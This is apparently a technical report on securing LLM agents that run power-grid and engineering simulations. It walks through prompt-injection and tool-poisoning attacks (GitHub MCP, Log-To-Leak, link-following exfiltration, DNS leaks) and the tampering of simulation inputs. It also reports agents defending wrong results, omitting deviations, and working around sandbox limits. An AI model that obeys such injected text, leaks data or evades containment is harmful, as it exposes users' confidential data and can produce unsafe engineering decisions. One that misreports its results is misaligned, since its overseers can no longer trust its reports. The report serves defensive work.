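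The interconnection study meets the first two conditions from the start, with the feeder model and the developer's file. With typed tools on a local server, the agent has no tool that sends data to an outsider. But if the engineer then connects a mail server so that the agent can send the finished report, a comment in the developer's file could lead the agent to email the feeder model to an address the developer chose. A web tool that only reads pages would make the same leak possible, because the agent can put data into the URL it requests and the site's owner can record the request.

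Of the feeder model, the developer's file and the mail tool, the mail tool is the easiest to remove, because the engineer can attach the report by hand in a minute. The study can't be done without the feeder model, and without the developer's file it would lack the plant the file describes. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, also considers the outward channel, here the mail tool, generally the easiest of the three to remove.

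Data can leak through channels that are not obvious. Willison describes a case from July 2026 in which Ayush Paul extracted information through Claude's web-fetching tool. The tool could open only addresses that the user had entered, that a search had returned, or that appeared on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

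A code-running tool such as MATLAB's is an outward channel because the code can open web addresses. A study run through it meets all three conditions without a mail tool, unless something else restricts its network access. A typed tool that loads power networks from web addresses, like the one in RTE's server, could in principle send data out in the address. The finished report can also leak data, though more slowly. A developer's comment could lead the agent to add feeder details in an appendix, and the utility may then send the report to that developer, so someone should read the whole report before it goes out.

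Some recent results suggest that the best agents can now have all three capabilities and still be safe. Willison reports a test, commissioned by Anthropic from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's automatic approval mode. He would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that the mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that a project's instructions present as necessary. The attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, and even if those were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 4%. These results don't justify leaving a mail tool connected to save a little work.

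Removing the channel through which data can leave protects only confidentiality. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, available since June 2026, limits outgoing requests that could carry stolen data. OpenAI warns that, even in this mode, hidden instructions can still reach the model and affect the accuracy of its answer.

### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows all three conditions in a single legitimate server. GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and its official MCP server gives an agent access to a user's account. Anyone can file an issue, usually a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers set up a test account with a public game and several private projects, then hid instructions in an issue they filed on the game.

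The user asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the game's open issues. Claude read the hostile issue, fetched information from the private repositories, and put it into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the fictional user's plan to move to South America, and a salary. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose to always allow calls.

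heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* stresses that the attack used no bug in the server. The NSA attributes it to the blanket access that users grant and speaks of "malicious or compromised tools", although every tool in the demonstration was honest. Narrower access would have prevented this theft, since the task involved only the public repository. But Invariant Labs has a point in calling the problem architectural, because an agent whose task needs private data would remain exposed. The company sells tools against such attacks, and it reports one successful demonstration on an older model rather than a success rate.

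Engineering teams that keep model files in private repositories could lose them in the same way. Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. This rule suits software maintenance, but it would block the interconnection study if the developer's file and the feeder model were in separate repositories, because the agent has to combine them. The utility would instead need a rule that prevents the agent from writing anywhere the developer can read once the agent has read the developer's file.

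### Log-To-Leak

A malicious tool server can supply the untrusted text and also receive the leaked data. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a form of tool poisoning in which the agent does its normal work and then makes one extra call to a logging tool on the attacker's server. A description on that server presents the call as a required step. In the call, the agent sends the user's request, the name of the last legitimate server it used, that server's response and the agent's own answer. The attacker has no access to this information before the call.

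The test used 555 requests on five servers, for GitHub, Mapbox (maps), PayPal, YFinance (market data) and Playwright (browser control). Five differently worded descriptions contained the instruction, and the results are averaged across them. An attack counted as successful if the logging call came directly after the last legitimate call and before the answer.

| Model | GitHub | Mapbox | PayPal | YFinance | Playwright |
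|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 77.1% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 96.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 86.6% | 95.2% | 89.6% | 93.5% |

GPT-5 never produced a valid tool call on the last two servers, so its results there are not evidence of resistance. In the other 18 combinations, between 77% and 96% of the fields in successful calls were accurate. Hu and colleagues required an exact match for the request and the server's name, but only similar wording for the two responses.

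The wording mattered most for GPT-4o. On the GitHub tasks, a description with only an instruction to use the logging tool worked in at most 12.4% of runs. The best full version, which also specified when to call the tool, gave a formal reason and forbade skipping the call, worked in 66.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't require this refinement, since a less structured instruction already worked in at least 98.9% of runs on every server.

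Hu and colleagues measured how much the attack disturbed the user's task by comparing completion rates with and without the attack. The rate changed by at most 6.63 percentage points in 16 of the 18 combinations, but GPT-5's rate fell by 21.5 points on GitHub and 18.4 on Mapbox. On YFinance and Playwright, the models completed under a quarter of the tasks even without an attack, so an unchanged rate there is weak evidence that the attack did not disturb the task. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged rate also does not show that users would fail to notice the extra call. The call appeared in the visible trace in both Cursor and Claude Desktop, where an attentive user could have seen it.

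In the interconnection study, the last legitimate call writes the report and returns only a confirmation and a file location. The attacker would therefore learn the engineer's question and the agent's answer, including any voltages in it, but not the feeder summary from an earlier call. The attacker might request the summary with a different instruction, though Hu and colleagues did not measure this.

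Three defences only reduced GPT-4o's rate on GitHub from 62.6% to between 55.4% and 60.5%. One detector accepted all 100 poisoned descriptions, and another flagged 91 of them but also 136 of 159 harmless ones. Hu and colleagues recommend that the host authorize such extra calls separately, but they did not test this. The main test used models from 2024 and 2025 and did not involve a simulator. Shaikh and Montaruli found low rates for newer Claude models on other poisoned descriptions, which suggests that those models would also resist this attack better than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

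### What a local language model changes

If the utility runs Grid-Orch's language model on its own machines, no provider receives the feeder model, so a provider's retention terms and the location of its staff no longer matter. Liu and colleagues also describe an air-gapped installation, which has no connection to outside networks, and state that it keeps circuit files and results inside the utility's security perimeter.

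The air gap provides that guarantee. Without it, even a local language model with a mail tool can send the feeder model to an attacker, just as a hosted one can. It may even be more likely to, because the models a utility can run itself don't always resist injection well. GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, made the extra logging call in 85% to 95% of runs. The NSA recommends local MCP servers for private data, but a local server protects little if another tool can send the data out.

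An air gap would stop a logging call from reaching a remote server, but the developer's file still has to come in and the report has to go out, perhaps on a removable drive. A malicious server inside the gap could save the logged data to a file that leaves on the same drive, and the report could contain feeder data that the engineer overlooked. Anyone with access to Grid-Orch's database can also still read the chat histories and circuit files it stores.

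For a utility that cannot maintain an air gap, which tools the agent has matters more than where the model runs. A local model with a mail tool could send the feeder data to anyone who can get the agent to read a file, whereas a hosted model with no tool for sending data out discloses it to one known company, under a contract and usually for a limited time.

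## Altered inputs and false simulation results

An attacker can get a particular answer from a simulation by changing just one number that the solver reads, without any data leaving the utility. The solver then calculates the altered case correctly, and the report looks normal apart from its conclusion.

Engineering models contain many values that can falsify a result if someone alters them. Suppose a bracket carries a stress of 200 megapascals and its steel yields at 250, giving a safety factor of 250/200 = 1.25, which is below the required 1.5. If someone changes the steel's yield strength to 320 in the material entry, the factor becomes 1.6 and the bracket passes. Boundary conditions, which describe how a part is held or what acts on its edges, can also be altered. Fixing an edge that can move in reality changes where the stress appears. Loosening the convergence tolerance makes the solver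 stop before the answer has settled. None of these edits deletes a file or sends data out, so tools that look for intrusions and leaks have little to detect.

### A voltage check with smaller loads

Engineers often approximate the voltage at the end of a short line, fed from a source at its nominal voltage, as

V ≈ 1 − (RP + XQ)

R is the line's resistance, and X is its reactance, the opposition to current that arises from magnetic fields. P is the real power the load draws, which does useful work, and Q is the reactive power, which flows back and forth. All values are in per unit. With R = 0.04, X = 0.06, P = 0.8 and Q = 0.4, the voltage drop is 0.032 + 0.024 = 0.056. The voltage is therefore 0.944, which is below the 0.95 limit.

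If hidden text leads the agent to scale the loads by 0.8, P becomes 0.64 and Q becomes 0.32. The voltage drop is then 0.0448 and the voltage is about 0.955, which passes. In this approximation, cutting the loads by more than about 11% would be enough to pass.

An exact solution for this line gives voltages of 0.940 with the true loads and 0.953 with the scaled loads, so the outcome is the same. The solver's power balance closes in both cases. With the true loads, the source supplies 0.836, of which the load takes 0.800 and the line loses 0.036. With the scaled loads, it supplies 0.663, of which the load takes 0.640 and the line loses 0.023. A physics check finds nothing wrong because a feeder with 20% less load is physically possible. Comparing the loads with those in the utility's approved feeder model reveals the change.

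In the interconnection study, a dishonest developer would want larger loads instead, because load offsets the voltage rise from a solar plant. If a plant on the same line produces 2.0 of real power and the load draws 0.4 real and 0.2 reactive power, the voltage is about 1 + 0.04 × 1.6 − 0.06 × 0.2 = 1.052, which is above the 1.05 limit. Raising the load by a quarter lowers the voltage to 1.045.

Grid-Orch has six tools for creating, editing, deleting and assigning load profiles, which describe how each load varies over time, so an agent can alter a profile with an ordinary call. According to Liu and colleagues, successive calls in a conversation act on the same live circuit. A profile edited early therefore affects every later result that uses it, while the circuit file on disk stays as the planners approved it. They also point out that an engineer can trace each analysis step to a tool call,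 which makes it less likely that the model will invent a number. But a result computed from an altered profile can be false without the model inventing anything. The edit would appear in the log, but somebody would have to notice it and know that the study did not require it.

### What each check catches

No single check detects every way of producing a false result. The table shows which of four kinds of tampering in the interconnection study each check would expose.

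| Check | Loads scaled in the working circuit | Solver altered | Wrong number in the report | False plant data from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the solved circuit with the approved input file | Yes | No | No | No |
| Review a recorded list of changes | Yes, if the list is complete | No | No | No |
| Check power balance and convergence | No | Sometimes | No | Only if the data is physically impossible |
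| Rerun from the approved file on a separate system | Yes | Yes, unless that system is altered too | Yes | No |
| Fill the report's tables from solver output | No | No | Yes | No |

The comparison has to use the circuit in the solver's memory, since that circuit can be altered without changing the file on disk. The server can export the circuit just before the final calculation, and an ordinary program can compare it with the approved feeder model element by element. The only difference should be the new plant. Comparing hashes would not work, because adding the plant changes the hash even if nothing else was altered.

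The server should write the list of changes, because the language model could leave out the important one. The list also helps with honest mistakes. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) warns that a language model correcting a simulation input can disrupt parts that were already working. With a code-running tool, the list may be incomplete, because the code can change a value without using a tool that records it.

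Conservation checks can expose faults that comparison with measured data cannot. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, asked agents to build models of physical devices in Modelica, a language that describes systems through their equations, and then tested the models as a client would test a supplier's work. One model, of a battery-powered drive train, matched the measurements to within 1.03 times the sensor noise and passed five further experiments that no agent had seen. But in the first experiment, its motor drew 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy. A power balance exposed the cause. In a motor of this type, the same constant relates current to torque and speed to voltage, but the agent had fitted it as two separate numbers.

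An independent rerun will reproduce the false 0.953, even with a different solver on a different computer, if the second engineer starts from the circuit that the agent exported. The second engineer should instead start from the approved feeder model and the developer's original file, and add the plant again.

In the last check, a program copies each voltage from the solver's output into a table in the report, compares it with the limits and marks it as a pass or fail. The language model writes only the commentary. This would prevent the model from reporting 1.07 as 1.04. It would not help with the scaled loads, because the solver did output 0.953.

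False data from the developer is the hardest to detect because the original file is wrong. The utility needs evidence from elsewhere, such as an equipment certificate or a test of the finished plant. In Xia's OpenDSS test, accurate smart meters provided that evidence when the plants' own data was false. A substation meter would also expose the scaled loads, because it would read 0.836 where the simulation gives 0.663. This check works only for studies of present conditions, since a meter can't measure the demand expected in ten years.

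### Ordinary mistakes by simulation agents

An agent can also produce a false result when nobody is attacking it. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) sorts an agent's errors by their effect, using the time step of a molecular simulation as an example. If the user asks for 2 femtoseconds and the agent sets 1, the error is benign because the simulation runs more slowly but remains valid. If the agent sets 10, the error is loud because the simulation crashes. If it sets 3, the error is silent because the simulation finishes but its thermodynamics are wrong.

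Silent errors are common in the only test that gives comparable figures for mechanical engineering. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), the eight best open-weight models failed to produce a successful solver run in 9.9% of tasks. In another 17.1%, the simulation ran but contained physical or kinematic errors that were hard to detect, so nearly one in five of the simulations that ran was wrong. The best proprietary model found roughly as many human errors in the test's tasks and reference solutions as it made itself on the first two levels.

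Earlier simulation agents had higher reported pass rates, at 80–85% for the fluid-flow software OpenFOAM and 93% for the multi-physics framework MOOSE. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) cites these figures but argues that the tests mostly involved one kind of physics at a time, with errors that showed up as failed runs or malformed inputs. It describes agents that defended a wrong result with plausible physical arguments and, when questioned further, elaborated on the defence instead of correcting the physics. Asking an agent whether its result is sound is therefore a poor check. In *MDGYM* (2026), a benchmark for molecular simulation, agents often failed to keep a simulation running, and the numbers they did extract were usually wrong.

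Frochte and Schmidt tested sixteen language models and found large differences between them. Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex solved the first four tasks in every repetition, while almost half of the language models never matched the data to within the noise. In 48 runs, the agent delivered a model that used permitted components but failed the test of its behavior. In 40 of these runs, the delivered model already missed the threshold on the data the agent had used to fit it, and the agent reported the deviation in about half of those 40. When Frochte and Schmidt stated the threshold in the task, the agents compared their results with it and more of the delivered models passed. A utility should therefore include the voltage limits in its request, even if they seem obvious.

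A language model can warn of a simulator's limitation in its report without taking it into account in its conclusion. *SIRIS* (2026) tested this with simulators of computer systems rather than physical equipment. In 41 conversations, the language model stated the simulator's limitation in its first answer but chose a wrong design, and its choice stayed wrong for the rest of the conversation.

Automated checks reduce these errors but do not eliminate them. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) cites a study in which language models wrote code for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. A syntax checker, a compiler and a model checker raised the code's success rate from 47% to 72%. It is not yet known whether such checks would catch most of the errors in simulation models.

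None of these studies included an attacker, so their error rates are a baseline for honest mistakes and don't measure tampering. An honest mistake can push a result in either direction, and some will make a sound plant appear to fail in the simulation. An attacker chooses the direction and keeps the change plausible. For example, scaling the loads to 80% of their correct values may go unnoticed, but scaling them to 10% would probably be noticed.

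A single false report rarely shows whether the cause was a mistake or an attack, and frequent mistakes make attacks harder to recognise. The log can help, because it shows whether the agent made the change just after reading the developer's file. A pattern across several studies can also help. If mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt an applicant, five in a row in the applicant's favour would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. After a mistake, the utility can correct the study and carry on, but after an attack it should keep the evidence and re-examine every study that used files from the same source.

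### Sabotage of calculations before agents

Attackers tampered with engineering calculations long before language models could run them. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes malware, with core components from 2005, that altered the results of high-precision calculation software. It changed programs in memory as Windows read them from disk, using 101 rules to recognise particular sequences of instructions. One inserted routine scaled the values in three arrays of numbers, which could introduce small, systematic errors. The malware did not change the user's input files, so comparing them with approved copies would not have revealed the tampering.

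SentinelLABS notes that checking the calculation on a separate system would foil this kind of sabotage. But fast16 also spread to other computers on the same network, which made it more likely that a second computer would give the same wrong answer. A rerun on the same network may therefore not be an independent check.

SentinelLABS named three likely targets: LS-DYNA (used for crash simulations), the structural engineering suite PKPM, and the water-modelling platform MOHID. Symantec's *Fast16* later confirmed that LS-DYNA and a second simulator, AUTODYN, were targets, and concluded that the tampering was almost certainly meant to disrupt nuclear weapons research. The tampering began only in full-scale runs of a particular kind, so an engineer who tested the installation with a small standard problem would probably have got the right answer.

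Nobody has established how well the sabotage worked. Changing single outputs can leave them inconsistent with related values, and Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed. Symantec also found signs that the attackers added support for an older version of the software after a newer one, perhaps because users went back to the older version after seeing anomalies. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that the attackers aimed to make engineers believe their tests were failing. If so, the false results were meant to make a working design appear to fail, and an engineer checking only for false passes would miss them.

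The developers of fast16 had to write a Windows driver and tailor their rules to as many as ten builds of the target software. An attacker whose text reaches an agent may need only a valid tool call, but an engineer can still find the changed load in the circuit and in the server's log. No public report appears to describe sabotage of an engineering calculation through a language-model agent.

### From a study to physical equipment

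People normally apply the results of a planning study to the network. In the interconnection study, one engineer approves the plant, another calculates new settings for the voltage regulators, and a technician enters them. All three may see the final voltages but not the loads used to calculate them. The error might become apparent only months later, when the voltage at neighbouring customers exceeds the limit on a sunny day with little demand.

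CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published jointly with agencies from six other countries, covers AI in the systems that monitor and control physical processes. It describes predictive machine-learning models as running closer to the equipment, and language models as typically running in business networks, where they may work on data exported from the control systems. The agent in the interconnection study fits this description of language models. Its separation from the equipment can prevent it from operating a switch, but a false result can still reach the equipment as an approved setting.

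CISA warns that manipulated AI data, models and software can cause incorrect outcomes or bypass safety measures. It also warns that operators who rely too much on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed. It adds that regulators may require an audit trail of AI-driven decisions, which may be hard to produce. For a simulation agent, the exported circuit and the list of changes would supply much of that trail.

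A digital twin, a simulation that live measurements keep in step with real equipment, provides a shorter route. Its automatic calibration can hide false inputs. If somebody scales the loads in the twin of the example line by 0.8 while the real voltage stays at 0.944, the calibration can match that voltage by raising R and X by a quarter, to 0.05 and 0.075. The drop is again 0.032 + 0.024 = 0.056, so the twin matches the measured voltage although both its loads and its line are wrong. It would then overestimate the voltage rise from a new solar plant's real power by a quarter, and the utility might refuse a plant that its network could carry. Measuring the power entering the line would reveal the error, but more voltage readings under similar conditions would not.

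An altered input can affect physical equipment most directly through a control link. In the WinCC demonstration, hidden text in a PDF led to a command to switch on a pump. If one agent can both run the simulation and write to the control system, a false result can take effect without anyone reading it first.

Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that detecting manipulated data is not enough to protect such systems, and that trust should depend on both where the data came from and whether it is physically plausible. The scaled loads support checking the origin of data, because they are physically plausible and can be identified only by where they came from. Hatami and colleagues also point out that a protective relay in a power grid may work on a 4-millisecond cycle, while one method of authenticating signals needs 15 to 20 seconds of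 data. Slow checks, including the comparison with the approved feeder model, must therefore be finished before anyone loads the new settings.

Protection that does not depend on the study can limit the damage if those checks fail. For example, an inverter that disconnects itself above a fixed voltage will protect neighbouring customers even when the study's results are false, provided that the voltage limit did not come from the same study.

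## Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses an agent's programs can reach. This does not prevent hidden text from hijacking the agent, but it reduces the damage a hijacked agent can do. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, estimates that most users of such agents run them without one, though it calls the evidence anecdotal.

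### Checks on submitted code in PyCFX-MCP

The weakest form of containment inspects code before running it. Ansys uses it in PyCFX-MCP, the MCP server for its fluid-flow program CFX. One of the server's seven tools runs Python code that the model sends. The server first parses the code into a syntax tree, a structured list of its statements and function calls, and rejects anything its rules forbid. It also restricts which modules the code can import and which of Python's built-in functions it can use. Another tool checks code without running it. Ansys says this protection is "not an operating-system or container sandbox".

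Hidden text might lead the model to write code that opens a file of stored passwords. If the rules block Python's file-opening function, the code fails before it does any harm. Such checks also catch honest mistakes. A server for the CAD library build123d has a similar tool, *validate_code*, and its entry in Glama's directory of MCP servers recommends running it before a long script.

But the code can still control CFX through ready-made objects that PyCFX-MCP provides, and the server's workflow tool accepts file paths. CFX is a separate program on the engineer's computer, so it writes files with the rights of the engineer's account, and the limits on Python don't apply. A similar server for OpenDSS would have the same gap, because some OpenDSS commands can reach the operating system and would appear in the Python code being checked only as quoted text.

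### Why limits outside the language are stronger

Python programs can inspect their own objects, and a harmless object often leads, through a few links, to one that can open files. The checks on submitted code have to block every such route, because an attacker needs only one. They also run in the same process as that code, so code that gets past them may be able to switch them off.

The operating system's kernel is a better place to enforce the limits, because every program, whatever its language, has to go through it to open a file or a connection. *InferD* (2026) relies on this for a decoy server that receives web addresses from attackers. The kernel blocks the decoy's outgoing connections, so a bug in the decoy can't make it contact those addresses.

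*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, restricts network connections by altering a function inside Node.js, the program that runs the assistant's JavaScript. This check applies to extensions that connect through Node.js, but an extension could start a separate program that would not have to pass it. For classified work, *enclawed* requires the organisation to add network controls in the kernel.

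### From a restricted account to a separate host

The simplest limit outside the programming language is to run the solver under a separate user account. Ansys' *Python Code* warns that code inside a project for its structural program Mechanical can run with the same privileges as Mechanical. If Mechanical runs under an account that can open only one project folder, the code can open only that folder too. However, an ordinary account can usually still connect to the network and read files shared among all users of the computer.

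The operating system can restrict individual programs further. The NSA recommends AppContainers on Windows, and seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux on Linux. *Sandlock* (2026) combines two Linux features that need no administrator rights and adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's start. It can also apply different limits to successive stages of a job. In the interconnection study, one stage, with no access to the feeder model, could turn the developer's file into a plain list of elements, and the next could simulate the plant from that list.

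A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network but shares the computer's kernel. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) would require a container or virtual machine for every MCP server, with read-only files outside named folders, a list of permitted addresses, and limits on processor time, memory and disk. *InferD* points out that a container can connect to anything by default, which is why the list of addresses matters. The software that runs containers changes the workstation's firewall rules directly, so an engineer may wrongly believe that the firewall blocks the solver.

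A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who breaks that kernel still has to break the virtualization software to reach the workstation. Some products fall between containers and virtual machines. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes running agents' code in gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a container and the real kernel, or in Kata, which wraps each container in a small virtual machine. A separate host shares no hardware with the workstation.

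| Containment | What a hijacked agent could still reach in the interconnection study |
|---|---|
| Checks on submitted code | Everything the solver can reach under the engineer's account, and anything the checks miss |
| Restricted account | The two circuit files, files open to all users, and the network unless a rule blocks it |
| Container | The folders the engineer connects to it, the network unless a rule blocks it, and the rest of the computer if the kernel has a flaw |
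| Virtual machine | Shared folders, the network unless a rule blocks it, and the rest of the computer if the virtualization software has a flaw |
| Separate host | The files copied to it, and whatever its network connections lead to |

The order holds only if the other settings are equal. A container with no network access may protect the feeder model better than a separate host that can reach the whole company network.

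### Why simulators are hard to contain

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox protects only if all relevant effects pass through it. Simulation servers often break this condition because the solver is a separate program. PyCFX-MCP can start CFX or attach to a session that is already running. Ansys' *User guide* for its Python interface to Fluent, another fluid-flow program, describes starting Fluent as a background server. If a utility put only the MCP server in a container and let it connect to a solver on the workstation, the solver would open the developer's file outside the container.

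The MCP server for MAPDL is one of the few with a documented container deployment. Ansys says it works with MAPDL running locally, remotely or in Docker, a common container system. Running MAPDL in Docker limits what the solver can do, but the MCP server also runs arbitrary Python. If the server stays on the workstation, that Python runs there too, outside the container, so both the solver and the server need to be contained.

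According to the security notes on Glama for a server for the open-source CAD program FreeCAD, users should get container images (the files from which containers start) from official or trusted sources and avoid running containers with administrator rights. Liu and colleagues suggest running each OpenDSS engine in its own container, which would also work as containment.

Graphical programs need a display, and connecting a container to the engineer's screen opens another channel between the container and the engineer's machine. Under X11, the older display system on Linux, one program can read what the user types into another. *architecture detailed*, the documentation of another FreeCAD server, describes a windowless mode for batch work, which avoids this problem. Some planning tools, including PSS/E, run on Windows, so a virtual machine is usually the practical choice for them.

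Commercial solvers often need a licence server on the company's internal network, so blocking all connections would stop them from starting. The sandbox can allow that one address and port. Solvers that run on a graphics processor need direct access to the card. In a container, they use the driver in the workstation's kernel, which gives an attacker more privileged code to probe for flaws. A virtual machine can take over the whole card, but then nobody else can use it. No published test of an agent sandbox appears to include either a licence server or a solver running on a graphics processor.

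On a shared computing cluster, the agent submits a job and a scheduler starts it on another machine, usually under the engineer's cluster account. A sandbox on the workstation does not restrict the job there. The job needs its own container, with access to the study's folder but not the engineer's whole home directory. The scheduler should also limit how many jobs the account can run and for how long.

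General-purpose sandboxes also tend to be designed for short jobs. Glama's *MCP Server Code Execution Mode* lists a default time limit of 30 seconds and a maximum of 120 for one such sandbox. That is enough for a voltage check, but an airflow simulation can run for hours. Without a limit, a hijacked agent could occupy the machine and its licences indefinitely. nanoHUB's *Security and input hardening*, written for scientific simulation tools, recommends multiplying the numbers of mesh cells, time steps and parameter combinations to estimate the work before a job starts. A million cells, 10,000 steps and 50 combinations make 5 × 10¹¹ cell updates, and the server can refuse anything above a fixed ceiling. nanoHUB also advises stopping all the solver's related processes when time runs out, because stopping only the program that launched the solver may leave the solver running.

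Copying only the expected result files out of the sandbox, under names the server chose, is safer than sharing a folder between the sandbox and the workstation. A shared folder avoids copying files that can take up many gigabytes, but a hijacked agent could leave a script in it. The script would have the engineer's full rights if the engineer opened it outside the sandbox.

### Limits on outgoing connections

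The solver in the interconnection study needs no network access, because OpenDSS has no licence server and a stdio server communicates with its host without a network connection. Blocking all network access from the sandbox would therefore not interfere with the study, and it would prevent a compiled component in the developer's file from sending the feeder model out. The desktop application needs a separate rule because it has to reach the language-model provider, unless the utility runs a local model.

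For programs that do need network connections, the usual starting point is default denial, which blocks every destination not explicitly allowed. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, an agent can reach only a name service, a gateway to its tools and the model provider. The paper specifies allowed destinations by name because their numerical addresses can change.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking private address ranges, internal hostnames, the loopback address and the metadata addresses that give cloud machines their settings, unless they are clearly needed. One of *enclawed*'s default policies instead permits the private ranges, so that all outside traffic has to leave through the organisation's gateway. At a utility, the private ranges probably include measurement databases and other feeder models, so blocking them with an exception for a licence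 server would suit a solver better.

A filtering proxy is a program that all outgoing requests must pass through. The NSA recommends one that allows only specific web addresses and access methods. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which documents the training of an AI model, describes a proxy that looks inside encrypted connections and checks the site, path and method of each request. It could allow downloads from one folder of a site and refuse uploads. It can also log what a policy would block without blocking it, which would help a utility find out what network access an unfamiliar solver needs. Setup can run under a looser policy, but the proxy closes every connection opened under that policy before the agent runs its first command. *SNAS* (2026) describes a system that checks traffic at the computer running the sandbox and again at a proxy, so the second check still works if an attacker takes over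 that computer.

Data can leak even through an allowed destination. If the utility allows a cloud storage service, a rule based on the site's name can't distinguish the utility's account from one that the attacker opened there. Blocking uploads doesn't fully solve this, because a download request can contain data in its address. A program can also leak data through name lookups by putting it in the name it requests, under a domain the attacker controls. If each lookup carried 150 bytes, a one-megabyte feeder model would need about 6,700 lookups. These would stand out in a log, but a name service that answers every query would still let them through. *Avalon-M1* concludes that a policy has to fit the task as well as the host.

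### Tests of security, lost function and delay

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents a container system for MCP servers. Each server comes with a list of the kinds of access it needs, and the user approves the specific files and sites it can use. In the simplest test, a malicious server tried to steal a private login key. Without a sandbox, it succeeded. With the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it, and with file limits as well, it couldn't read the key.

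They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections and report that the container blocked nine attacks, including those from servers that contacted an unapproved site. Five of the servers carried attacks that the container could not stop, and it stopped another only in part. The servers were chosen to show different attacks, so these counts do not estimate how often a container would help in practice.

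The network limits also have gaps. The system looks up the IP addresses of permitted sites once, at start-up, and blocks all other addresses. If a permitted site changed its address, it would become unreachable, while any other site sharing a permitted address would be reachable. The container also downloads and installs the server before the limits take effect, so a malicious package could use the open network during installation, though only to send what the container already holds.

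Writing the access lists is a large part of the work, and Bühler and colleagues had a language model draft them. They contacted the developers of 96 servers about the drafts, but most never replied. The 80.9% accuracy in the abstract is based on the 21 who did give a verdict, of whom 17 accepted the draft and four rejected it. A more careful comparison used lists that two of the researchers wrote by hand, and 787 of 816 entries matched. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would stop a server from working properly but not weaken its security.

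By their measurements, the container added only 89 to 433 milliseconds to a server's start and less than one millisecond to each later operation. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) also found small delays for access rules on an isolated MCP test system, where all 151 probes confirmed that outside connections were blocked. A simple permission check added at most 0.1 milliseconds to copying a file, and the slowest policy added about 8 milliseconds. Grid-Orch's quickest system-wide voltage check took 4.2 seconds, so users would probably not notice the delay from either the container or the access rules. Two stricter data policies stopped unwanted copies of sensitive data, but also refused a legitimate private copy and an unrelated note that the agent tried to send after reading something sensitive. Such a policy might stop the agent from writing its report after it had read the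 feeder model.

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured lost function on a larger scale. They gave 12 coding agents 89 command-line tasks, three times each, under three sets of limits. The loosest gave agents administrator rights, an open network and writable files. The middle one removed only the administrator rights. The strictest also stopped programs from gaining extra privileges, made the system's files read-only, and allowed connections only to a fixed list of 205 domains plus the agent's own vendor. Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest limits, and the table covers the other 82.

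| Outcome (share of runs) | No limits | Ordinary account | Strictest limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

About three quarters of the drop in success had already appeared with an ordinary account. The strictest level tightened privileges, network and file access together, so the test can't show which of them caused the rest. Over all 89 tasks, success rates fell by between 7.1 points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5). Costs rose by 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna and by 167% for Grok 4.5. With only three trials per task, the agents' ranking is uncertain.

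The agents' success rate fell mainly on tasks that the limits interfered with. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest limits, it fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before deploying an agent, a utility can have an engineer run the study by hand inside the sandbox. If the usual procedure works there, the limits will probably reduce the agent's success rate only slightly.

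Nobody told the agents about the limits, and they seldom gave up when they hit one. On the two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues examined most closely, almost all the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling software from source when a download failed. The workarounds were harmless here, but they suggest that a hijacked agent may also try other routes after a refusal, so repeated refusals in a log are worth investigating. The test measured cost, not protection. Even the strictest setting let agents read every file their account could open, so it would not keep a feeder model confidential.

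All of these tests used general or coding tools. None measured how well a sandbox contains an agent that operates an engineering simulator.

### Misuse inside the sandbox

Bühler and colleagues could not block some attacks, including one from a server that tells the time. The server's poisoned description instructed the model to change the recipient when another server transferred cryptocurrency. The container did not block the transfer because it went through a permitted service. For the same reason, a container would not stop a unit converter whose description leads the agent to halve a solar plant's rating.

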